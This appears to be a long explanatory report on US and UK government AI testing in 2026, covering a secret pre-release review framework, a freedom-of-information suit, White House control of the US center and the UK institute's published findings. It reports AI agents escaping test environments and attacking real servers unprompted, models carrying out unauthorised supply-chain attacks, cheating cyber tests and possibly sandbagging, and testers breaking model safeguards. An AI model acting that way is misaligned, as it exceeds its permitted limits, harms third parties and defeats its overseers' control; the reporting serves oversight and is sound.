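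Budd did not oppose the NSA's new role and called the agency's expertise critical. He accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or disrupt it with malicious prompts or corrupted training data. He wanted the two bodies to work together, with the center free to publish "to the extent possible". That wording would let officials withhold anything truly dangerous, so it is hard to call his position careless about security.

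He argued from American competitiveness and did not claim that the public has a right to know what government testers find in products that millions of people use. That claim was closer to the original British case for a state tester. A Republican senator writing to a Republican White House had good reason to choose competitiveness. This argument fits the reports on Chinese models well, but it gives officials little reason to publish unflattering results about American ones.

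The order is unclear about who decides when to share test results with AI developers and researchers. It directs the agencies to share the assessments "as appropriate", and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Budd also wrote that the order lets the director decide when to share, but the phrase more naturally refers to the threshold for covered models, in which case the order does not specify who decides on sharing. On either reading, researchers without a clearance would depend on officials to release something they could lawfully see.

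The companies do not seem to have wanted a weaker center. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen the center a week before the Journal's report. But a company can want a capable center and still prefer that the center keep its findings private.

### A framework for companies only

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August, the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An unnamed White House official told Axios that the government did not intend to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

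That remark matters because the order had not asked for a secret framework. It called the benchmarking process "classified", and required only "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure" terms for the models that companies handed over. Those terms would protect a developer's trade secrets, but they don't obviously justify hiding the rules of the process.

A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House had no plans to release the document. Only participating companies would get the details. White House staff went over the framework with industry that day, while other companies, researchers and American allies had to guess at its contents.

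People briefed by officials described some of the framework's contents to the press. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, collects their accounts. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define "closed" or "advanced". Officials from several parts of the government carry out a 30-day review, during which the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs all access and restricts its own employees' use of it.

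The framework reportedly does not cover open models before or after release, possibly because the government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. But the exclusion weakens the argument for the pause, because the Chinese models in the center's published reports were open and so fell outside the review that the pause was supposed to accompany.

Members of Congress objected within days. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick the same month about the center's missing work on Chinese propaganda. The Congressional Research Service had already told members in July that they might consider whether voluntary testing was enough or whether to require some models to pass federal tests before release.

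In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) was the first article to report the letter. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) found that the White House still had not published the framework.

### The freedom of information suit

Protect Democracy had asked for the framework on 7 August, in freedom of information requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control office. It wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury clearinghouse that the White House had launched in July. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA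 Requests* (2026) also asked the agencies to justify anything they withheld, document by document.

Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources for the search. No agency had produced a record by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued all four in Washington and asked for a court order to speed up the process.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) does not seek classified information and expressly excludes the NSA's benchmarks and thresholds. Protect Democracy also did not sue the NSA or NIST, so a victory would reveal the rules of the process but not what the center had found in any model.

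Its main argument was that the government was using secret rules to decide who could have some of the world's most powerful technology, and when. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and a company left off the list of trusted partners cannot find out why. Nobody outside the government can check whether officials chose the partners on security grounds or as a favour. The group objected to the secrecy, but its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), says that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing.

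Protect Democracy also used an accident at OpenAI to make an argument about safety research. In July, models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the failure on 26 August. The same day, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' behaviour. Outside researchers could study the failure about six weeks after it happened, but they could not find out whether the government's new review would test for it.

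This is a better argument than a general appeal to openness because it identifies someone who could use the information. But tests for this kind of failure might be in the classified benchmarks, which the group had not requested, or the government might not have written any. The framework's text would help researchers mainly if it described what reviewers look for.

A deadline in Congress also made the case urgent. GOLD EAGLE relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them, and a senior official had said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Protect Democracy argued that members of Congress should see how the clearinghouse worked before they voted on the extension.

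The science office answered first, releasing 132 pages by 15 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of some of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, was surprised at how quickly the records arrived, then found that officials had blacked out almost everything of interest. The pages revealed almost nothing about the framework, but they showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

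Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer for Protect Democracy, told Marcus that keeping the rules known only to a few powerful officials and companies was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that openness could prevent. She expected to agree a timetable for further releases very soon. The same day, the two sides filed a report with the court that narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes.

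### The refusal and its legal grounds

On 30 October Cairncross's office refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement with Protect Democracy. Such agreements can set what agencies will search for and by when, but they don't normally require agencies to waive their exemptions.

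The letter covered all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the index that came with it.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions | What they protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | National security; information covered by another statute; privileged communications |
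| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners to AI companies, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | National security; information covered by another statute; confidential business information |

Exemption 1 is the most surprising, because it applies only to properly classified records and a White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. Long-standing rules allow this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part. Bot Mutiny's account does not show when the government marked the framework as classified.

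If the classification was valid, it also meant that the government could share the document only with company employees who held security clearances. The same limit would have applied to its messages about trusted partners. Protect Democracy had argued in September that a framework shared with private companies was probably unclassified, but that does not necessarily follow, since some company employees hold clearances.

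The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which also supports GOLD EAGLE, as its basis for Exemption 3. The act shields information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. It may well cover material that AI companies submitted, but it is harder to see how it covers seven pages of rules that officials wrote.

The Exemption 4 claim of business confidentiality is easier to understand. According to the index, officials chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies had given to Cairncross's office for national security purposes. Companies have a commercial interest in keeping their customers' names from rivals. That interest would not justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners from the lists, but the narrowed request asked only for the partners' identities.

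In the letter, the government claimed three of Exemption 5's protections for internal communications: those for communications with the president, discussions before a decision, and advice from lawyers. Courts generally do not let an agency treat a policy it has adopted as part of the discussion that led to it, so the protection for discussions before a decision is a weak basis for withholding a finished framework. The protection for presidential communications can extend to final documents, which may be why the government also claimed it.

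The draft executive order is a stronger candidate for Exemption 5, because it contains legal discussion between Cairncross's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It was the only record the government offered on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It dates from three days after Trump postponed the signing and nine days before he signed the final order. The index lists no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had specifically asked for them.

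The government asserted these grounds, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the court documents it reviewed by 6 November. A judge would usually give officials considerable leeway on national security, but could still order them to explain how a framework they had called unclassified became secret, or to release any parts that no exemption covered.

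## White House control and a partial return to publishing, September–December 2026

On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told the whole government to stop writing "artificial intelligence". By mid-October the US center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the same weeks, White House officials moved to direct the center themselves. The center also published some of its work, mostly guidance rather than results on particular models.

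### The order behind the name

AI researchers usually use the word "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The order gives the phrase a much wider meaning, which would include a spam filter. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it covers everything that federal law already counts as AI, which means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. Agencies must use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one.

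The new term could still enter the law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Wiley thought Kratsios's proposals might extend to the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards. By the day after the signing, NIST had retitled its main AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, but the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

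The order applied to every agency, so the new name is poor evidence of any change at the center. By contrast, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 name, he also listed six functions for the center. The 2026 name puts innovation before standards, the reverse of the 2025 name, and neither name mentions security.

### Who directs the center

On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick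 had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier.

Each version suits the side it came from, but both can be true. If Lutnick made the offer in April, the White House may already have been helping to run the center in May, when officials fought over who should test models, and in June, when Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who told the center to stop publishing its model reviews. Cairncross's office is outside the Commerce Department, so an invitation from Lutnick would help explain why the center took instructions from him.

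In November the Associated Press, relying on two former government officials, described a looser arrangement. They said the center's officials were to report to a White House office, and that the arrangement was informal and recent. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not name the office or mention the three officials from the October plan. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

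The two reports make it likely that White House officials gained more say over the center. They are much weaker evidence of how the arrangement works, because both rely on unnamed sources and they disagree about its form. An informal reporting line is also hard for outsiders to examine, since the center still formally belongs to the Commerce Department and there is no published order that Congress could ask officials to justify.

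Nobody at the center was in a strong position to resist the White House. Chris Fall took over in April, after the department dropped its first choice within days, and resigned a few months later. The center has had no permanent director since then, and the head of NIST fills in while running the rest of the agency. Other staff have also left. A permanent director would have more time, and perhaps more reason, to argue with the White House over a report.

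The move could make it easier to refuse freedom of information requests for the center's records, though it would not by itself put them beyond the law, because Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices both handle such requests. In October the government had already claimed the protection for communications with the president when it refused to release its framework for testing models. Officials who work for the president's advisers will probably have more opportunities to make that claim than officials at a standards agency.

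### The intelligence chief as AI czar

On 4 October, eight days before the report about the three officials, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal work on AI. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes the post as White House AI czar.

The two announcements do not show that the spy agencies had taken over the center. Neither article reports that Clayton has any power over its tests or publications. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The other members the article names are the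 chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

Clayton is not a career intelligence officer. He had been the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. His Senate confirmation hearing was only in July. Trump may have wanted an experienced regulator and lawyer whom he trusted, and Clayton's intelligence post may have had little influence on the choice.

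The reported chain of command leads to Kratsios and Cairncross, neither of whom runs an intelligence agency. This gives the White House control without requiring any intelligence agency to see test results. White House and intelligence-agency control may still converge. In May, Cairncross's office proposed a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Clayton now heads. If the White House revived that proposal, Clayton, who is also its AI czar, would gain the new center.

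The strongest evidence of control by an intelligence agency is still the NSA director's power under the June order, which does not cover the center's own agreements with companies. In the center's published work, the NSA appears as a partner. On 16 October, the center, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA released joint public guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control. This was closer collaboration than in 2024, when NSA specialists gave advice, but it does not show that the NSA could overrule the center.

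### Independence, influence and money

Critics of the new reporting line told the AP they feared the administration would politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages a programme on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy in the public interest. Others thought being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence, and perhaps more money.

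The center had less independence to lose than the critics suggest. Lutnick, a political appointee, had already rewritten its functions and dropped a director. He was also responsible for promoting American AI abroad, so a move to the White House could in principle reduce one conflict of interest. But the White House was also open to industry pressure, as Trump's late postponement of his executive order in May had shown. The critics have the better case on publication, because one of the two men who would now supervise the center's leaders was reportedly among those who gave the instruction to stop publishing.

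The argument about influence is more persuasive. The center cannot block a release, so a worrying test result matters only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. The government did act in June, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Sending test results straight to the White House might make such decisions quicker and better informed, but it would also make the results easier to ignore in private.

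Extra funding for the center is so far only a hope. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The US has far more of the leading AI companies, and the AI Action Plan added to the center's work.

The comparison understates what the US government can spend on testing, since the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories have their own budgets. But those bodies do much of their work in secret, while the center, which had been publishing reports on named models, has a small budget. Congress sets that budget, so influence in the White House would increase it only if the president asked for more and Congress agreed.

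### Guidance on AI that escapes control

The AP wrote on 8 November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That fits the center's reports on models, which the White House had reportedly paused in June, but it is too broad for the center's other work, since the guidance with the NSA and CISA came out three weeks before the article.

That document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It covers "control incidents", which it defines as significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The definition excludes cases where an attacker caused the behaviour, for example by planting malicious instructions in text that the agent reads. It would include an agent that, on its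 own initiative, copied itself, made an unauthorised payment or broke into another company's computers.

This is safety work under the older distinction between safety and security, because there is no adversary. Lutnick did not include loss of control among his examples in 2025, but sixteen months later the center treated it as a practical problem in a publication co-written with an intelligence agency. The most likely reason for the change is the behaviour of more capable models, such as those that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July.

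The practices follow the order of an incident: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should give an agent access only to what its task needs, and limit its network connections to an approved list where they can. They should close off ways for it to copy the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) and build a way to stop it quickly. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls. The last two practices are to notify the government and share information publicly after an incident.

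The three agencies marked the guidance "TLP:CLEAR", a cybersecurity label meaning that anyone may share it. But the guidance covered what companies should do, not what testers had found.

Other parts of NIST also kept publishing. On 2 November, its cybersecurity and privacy programme released *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an account of a May meeting with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. A week later, the programme released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which defines terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and invited comments until 18 December. Neither document came from the center, so they do not show whether the center's instructions had changed.

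### The DualChem benchmark

Some of the center's work became public on 28 October, when Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, released a benchmark the two had developed together. The benchmark, DualChem, measures how models handle ambiguous chemistry questions, such as one about a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests.

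FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test, for which experts put together 600 questions on subjects including how to design and make molecules. Reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked the questions. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best model reached about 67%.

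The models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. The researchers found no sign that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected this. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, was most surprised that models answered questions they had flagged. This suggests that training a model to recognise dangerous chemistry would not be enough to make it refuse.

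The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Sehwag said the team wanted to study uplift, the help a model adds, but the scores FedScoop reported measure how well models answer questions, not how much better novices do chemistry with a model than without one. A correct answer may be useless to someone who lacks the skill or equipment to apply it, and FedScoop gives no human score for comparison.

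Scale also withheld the test data. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said that models become too well fitted to widely available tests, so a government needs questions that no model has seen. Without the data, outside chemists cannot check whether the questions are realistic or the answers correct. Scale has a commercial interest in the method, and Fenkell said the company could build similar tests in any field the government chose.

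DualChem is weak evidence that officials had relaxed the pause. Scale and the center had announced their partnership in February 2025, long before the pause, and Scale, not the center, released the results. FedScoop's account gives only totals for the whole group of models, so a reader could not use it to choose between them.

### The uplift draft

On 24 November the center asked for public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period, which runs until 22 February 2027, gives outside researchers a chance to influence how the government measures uplift, one of the risks it cares about most.

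In the simplest studies, uplift is the difference between the success rates of a group with the model and a group without it, *p*₁ − *p*₀. If 15 of 50 people succeed without the model and 22 of 50 succeed with it, the uplift is 14 percentage points. But with groups that small, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the model might help a great deal or not at all. The result also depends on how skilled the participants are, how long they have, and whether the model's safeguards are on.

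When a method is public, a statistician can point out that 50 people per group is too few. But only a result on a named model can show whether that model helps people make weapons. Unlike a method, such a result can embarrass a company whose cooperation the center needs, warn its customers or show an attacker which model to use.

In 2024 the UK institute had instead published some results and kept the details of its methods confidential. The two policies are not exact opposites, because general advice on study design reveals much less than the test questions or the techniques used to get dangerous answers from a model.

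Nothing in the AP's November account suggested that the center had resumed its reports on named models. The uplift draft did not replace those reports because it was guidance on method.

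## What the UK institute published and withheld, 2025–2026

While the US center had reportedly paused its reports on models in 2026, the UK institute published more about named models than ever before. Many of its reports gave success rates and costs, and one described a serious failure in the institute's own testing. The institute was much less open about biology, where it published some notable figures without naming the models or describing the most sensitive tests.

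### Counting the output

UK AISI's public list of blog posts, which announce its reports, papers and software, has 97 entries from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The institute published 25 of them in the year before it changed its name and 72 in the 20 months afterwards, so the rate rose from about two posts a month to three and a half.

The table sorts the posts by main subject, based on their titles and summaries. Each post counts once, although a few would fit in two rows. For example, a July 2026 post about models cheating in cyber tests counts under alignment because it is more about how models behave than how well they hack.

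| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber abilities and defence | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment, control and autonomy | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Safeguards, attacks on models, and crime | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Testing methods and tools | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Models tested across several subjects | 3 | 1 | 0 |
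| Partnerships, plans and other news | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

Only two of the 2025 posts came before the renaming. The count treats a short partnership notice the same as a long technical report. It is also weak evidence that the new name encouraged openness, because the institute had only just passed 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and a growing staff publishes more. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a general turn to secrecy. AISI's research page is further evidence against one, with entries on 33 dates in 2025 and only two in 2024, though the page may not include all the earlier work.

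The institute published no post devoted to cyber until early 2026, although it had tested models' hacking skills since its first year. The most likely reason it began publishing more is that models became more capable. According to UK AISI, no model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time. The renaming is a less likely cause, because the cyber posts began about a year after it.

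The institute also began naming more of the models it studied. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems but had named only five in the titles and summaries of its posts. Titles and summaries from the first ten months of 2026 name seven more. Most of the models it had examined still had no public report of their own.

### Societal effects and alignment

The institute continued its work on societal effects under its new name, but no title or summary on the list after February 2025 mentions bias or discrimination. The societal chapter of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure.

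The institute published part of its persuasion research in the journal *Science*. It measured people's views on political issues before and after they talked to a model. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training in persuasion had a bigger effect than size. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But in a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot were about as well informed afterwards as people who used internet search. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election.

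On emotional dependence, the institute surveyed 2,028 people and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. It also studied an online forum for users of the companion service Character.AI. When the service went down, hourly posts rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many people described anxiety, poor sleep or other signs of withdrawal.

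A body concerned only with adversaries would have little reason to study this. AISI said it studies social effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out more diffuse economic or environmental ones. That rule doesn't obviously exclude bias, since the institute's own earlier study had found stereotypes in newer and better image generators. The exclusion of bias is easier to trace to Peter Kyle's February 2025 announcement.

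The institute also kept paying for societal work. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants for research on how society can withstand risks from AI. The call for applications had offered up to £200,000 per grant. AISI later advertised, with a June 2026 deadline, for staff to join its Human Influence team, which studies how AI affects people's attitudes and behaviour.

Alignment research grew more. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, which the institute runs with a coalition of partners to fund outside researchers, announced its first 60 projects and said its total funding had reached £27 million. Academics normally expect to publish their findings, so a government would find it harder to keep this research secret than the work of its own staff.

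The institute's own alignment research named the models it tested, and some of the results reflected badly on their developers. In November 2025 it published tests of three Claude models for misaligned behaviour, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In September 2026 it reported on supply-chain attacks, which compromise a system by tampering with software it relies on. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than the company's earlier models.

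The institute published research on harms with no clear perpetrator, which the Center for AI Policy had feared in 2025 it would not study. The Trends Report has a chapter on losing control of AI, which includes tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at under 5% of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded at more than 60%. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models deliberately underperforming. It found none that reasoned openly about doing so, though the search could have missed a model that hid its intentions.

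### What the institute published about hacking

In July 2026 the institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that two recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder reported in *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* that a long attempt on one of the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software, but the testers got past this by trying again.

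Some of this information would help a criminal choose a model, but UK AISI argued that defenders need to know how long they have to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

The same month, the institute published an assessment, conducted jointly with the US center, of the hacking abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It found that the model trailed the leading American closed models. About six weeks earlier, officials had reportedly told the US center to stop publishing its reviews, so at least one of the center's findings on a Chinese model reached the public through the institute during the pause.

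AISI published its most detailed cyber result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on 1 December. The test used a cyber range, a network of computers that testers build as a target. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at an attack that the institute thought would take a person about 20 hours. The December range was harder, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

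*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of Zero Energy, a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate Windows systems for corporate, management and research work. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that protects each machine. The AI model started on a computer inside the test with access to the network but no login for the company's systems. The testers told it to take control of the research systems by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password, and gave it no other guidance.

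GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs are a small sample. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), though even that rate would be a very large improvement on Sol's zero.

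The institute also published the median duration and cost, which were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's headline figure of five hours was far below both medians.

Zorz also lists the weaknesses the institute disclosed in its test. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in password protections. No security staff were watching the network or responding to alarms. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as internal, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A sceptic could cite these weaknesses to question what the result means for a real company.

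### What it published about biology

The Trends Report gives the institute's fullest public account of its work on chemistry and biology. It uses more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject, which the institute has kept private. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, which would put them at about 61% correct. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

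The report also covers how much models help novices. People without a scientific background tried to write a viral recovery protocol, which gives step-by-step instructions for producing live virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

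But readers cannot work out from an odds ratio alone how many people succeeded. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 1% of the internet group succeeded, a ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 4.5% succeeded with a model. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, the figure with a model would be about 34%, and if half did, about 82%. The report does not give the success rates, so the uplift in percentage points could be anything from small to very large.

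It gives even less detail about laboratory work. AISI says only that in its internal studies, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't say how many novices took part, what the tasks were, how often they succeeded or how a group without AI performed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* repeated the claim to readers, who had no way to judge it.

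| | Hacking: Zero Energy, December 2026 | Chemistry and biology: Trends Report, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, all named | Not named |
| Success | Number of successful runs | Scores relative to experts, and an odds ratio for novices |
| Laboratory or network test | Starting point, goal and defences described | One general statement about novices |
| Cost and time | $168 and 15.4 hours, $429 and 42.6 hours | Not given for the biology tasks |
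| Tasks | Described in detail | Types described, some names removed |
| Credited authors | A team | Individuals |

The last row is an exception to the general pattern. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, whereas the Trends Report (D’Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) names individual authors. The team credit alone does not show why, though the institute may want to protect the staff who attack computer networks.

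Part of the contrast between biology and cyber comes from the kind of report. The Trends Report does not name the models in either chapter, because it tracks two years of progress across many systems. Reports on individual chatbots allow a fairer comparison. The institute has published several on the hacking abilities of leading chatbots, but its list of posts includes none on biology.

The two biology posts of October 2026 dealt with specialised tools. In one, the institute examined protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This worked as a safeguard, but further training could undo it. In the other, the institute tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild a biological tool from a published paper. Agents that could do this would weaken any attempt to control who can use the tool.

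The institute was already this cautious before it took its present name, when it withheld its biology findings from the two joint reports of late 2024.

### The reasons for withholding

By December 2025 the institute was explaining why it withheld information. The Trends Report says AISI withheld the methods of its high-risk tests "to prevent misuse", and did not name models or companies because the report is meant to show trends, not compare products.

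The first reason is a good one for withholding task details, such as the prompts that got the most dangerous answers. But it is hard to see how the number of volunteers in a study could help an attacker.

An outside study shows how much a tester can disclose. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half worked with the internet alone, and half also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models gave no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure, completing all the core tasks needed to build a virus from scratch. The group with AI did better on 16 of 17 measures, so there may have been a smaller benefit.

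The institute's claim that novices "can succeed" is consistent with the trial, because it would be true even if few novices succeeded, or if nearly as many succeeded without AI. But the trial makes the missing numbers more important. A minister or biologist who read only the institute's sentence might well have expected a clearer result.

The second reason, avoiding comparisons, protects companies as well as the public. The Trends Report describes how the institute's experts attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two unnamed systems released six months apart. They broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique to break the second. Naming the company with the weak safeguards would help customers and legislators, but it could also help terrorists. The case for anonymity gets weaker once the company has fixed the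 fault or withdrawn the model.

The institute has not publicly explained why it names models in hacking reports but not in biology. The most likely explanation is that more people can act on a warning about hacking. A company can install updates and watch its network more closely, but hospitals and the public can't protect themselves from a new virus nearly as quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside the Zero Energy result, telling organisations that the risk had changed for all of them. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since a joint warning in June from the intelligence agencies of the UK, the US and three allies. Nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

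### Working ties with the security agencies

The NCSC, part of GCHQ, became more involved in the institute's daily work. In 2025 Kyle spoke of drawing on the NCSC's expertise. By 2026 the institute was consulting it on the design of harder cyber ranges. NCSC staff also helped review the defences of one range, Zero Energy, which SpecterOps, a private American firm, helped build.

In September 2025 the two bodies also published joint work exploring whether the rules for reporting software flaws could work for flaws in AI safeguards, and in spring 2026 they published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre published a case study, done with UK AISI, on finding errors in how computer systems are set up. The institute then ran a similar exercise on its own cloud platform and reported finding a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other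 users.

On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers had given AI agents a hacking challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people and organisations on the live internet without being told to. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it and published its account, with a technical report, a week later.

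AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that several of the institute's teams rebuilt the security of the tests with support from the NCSC. They restricted internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered their design. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing. Later that month it published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack.

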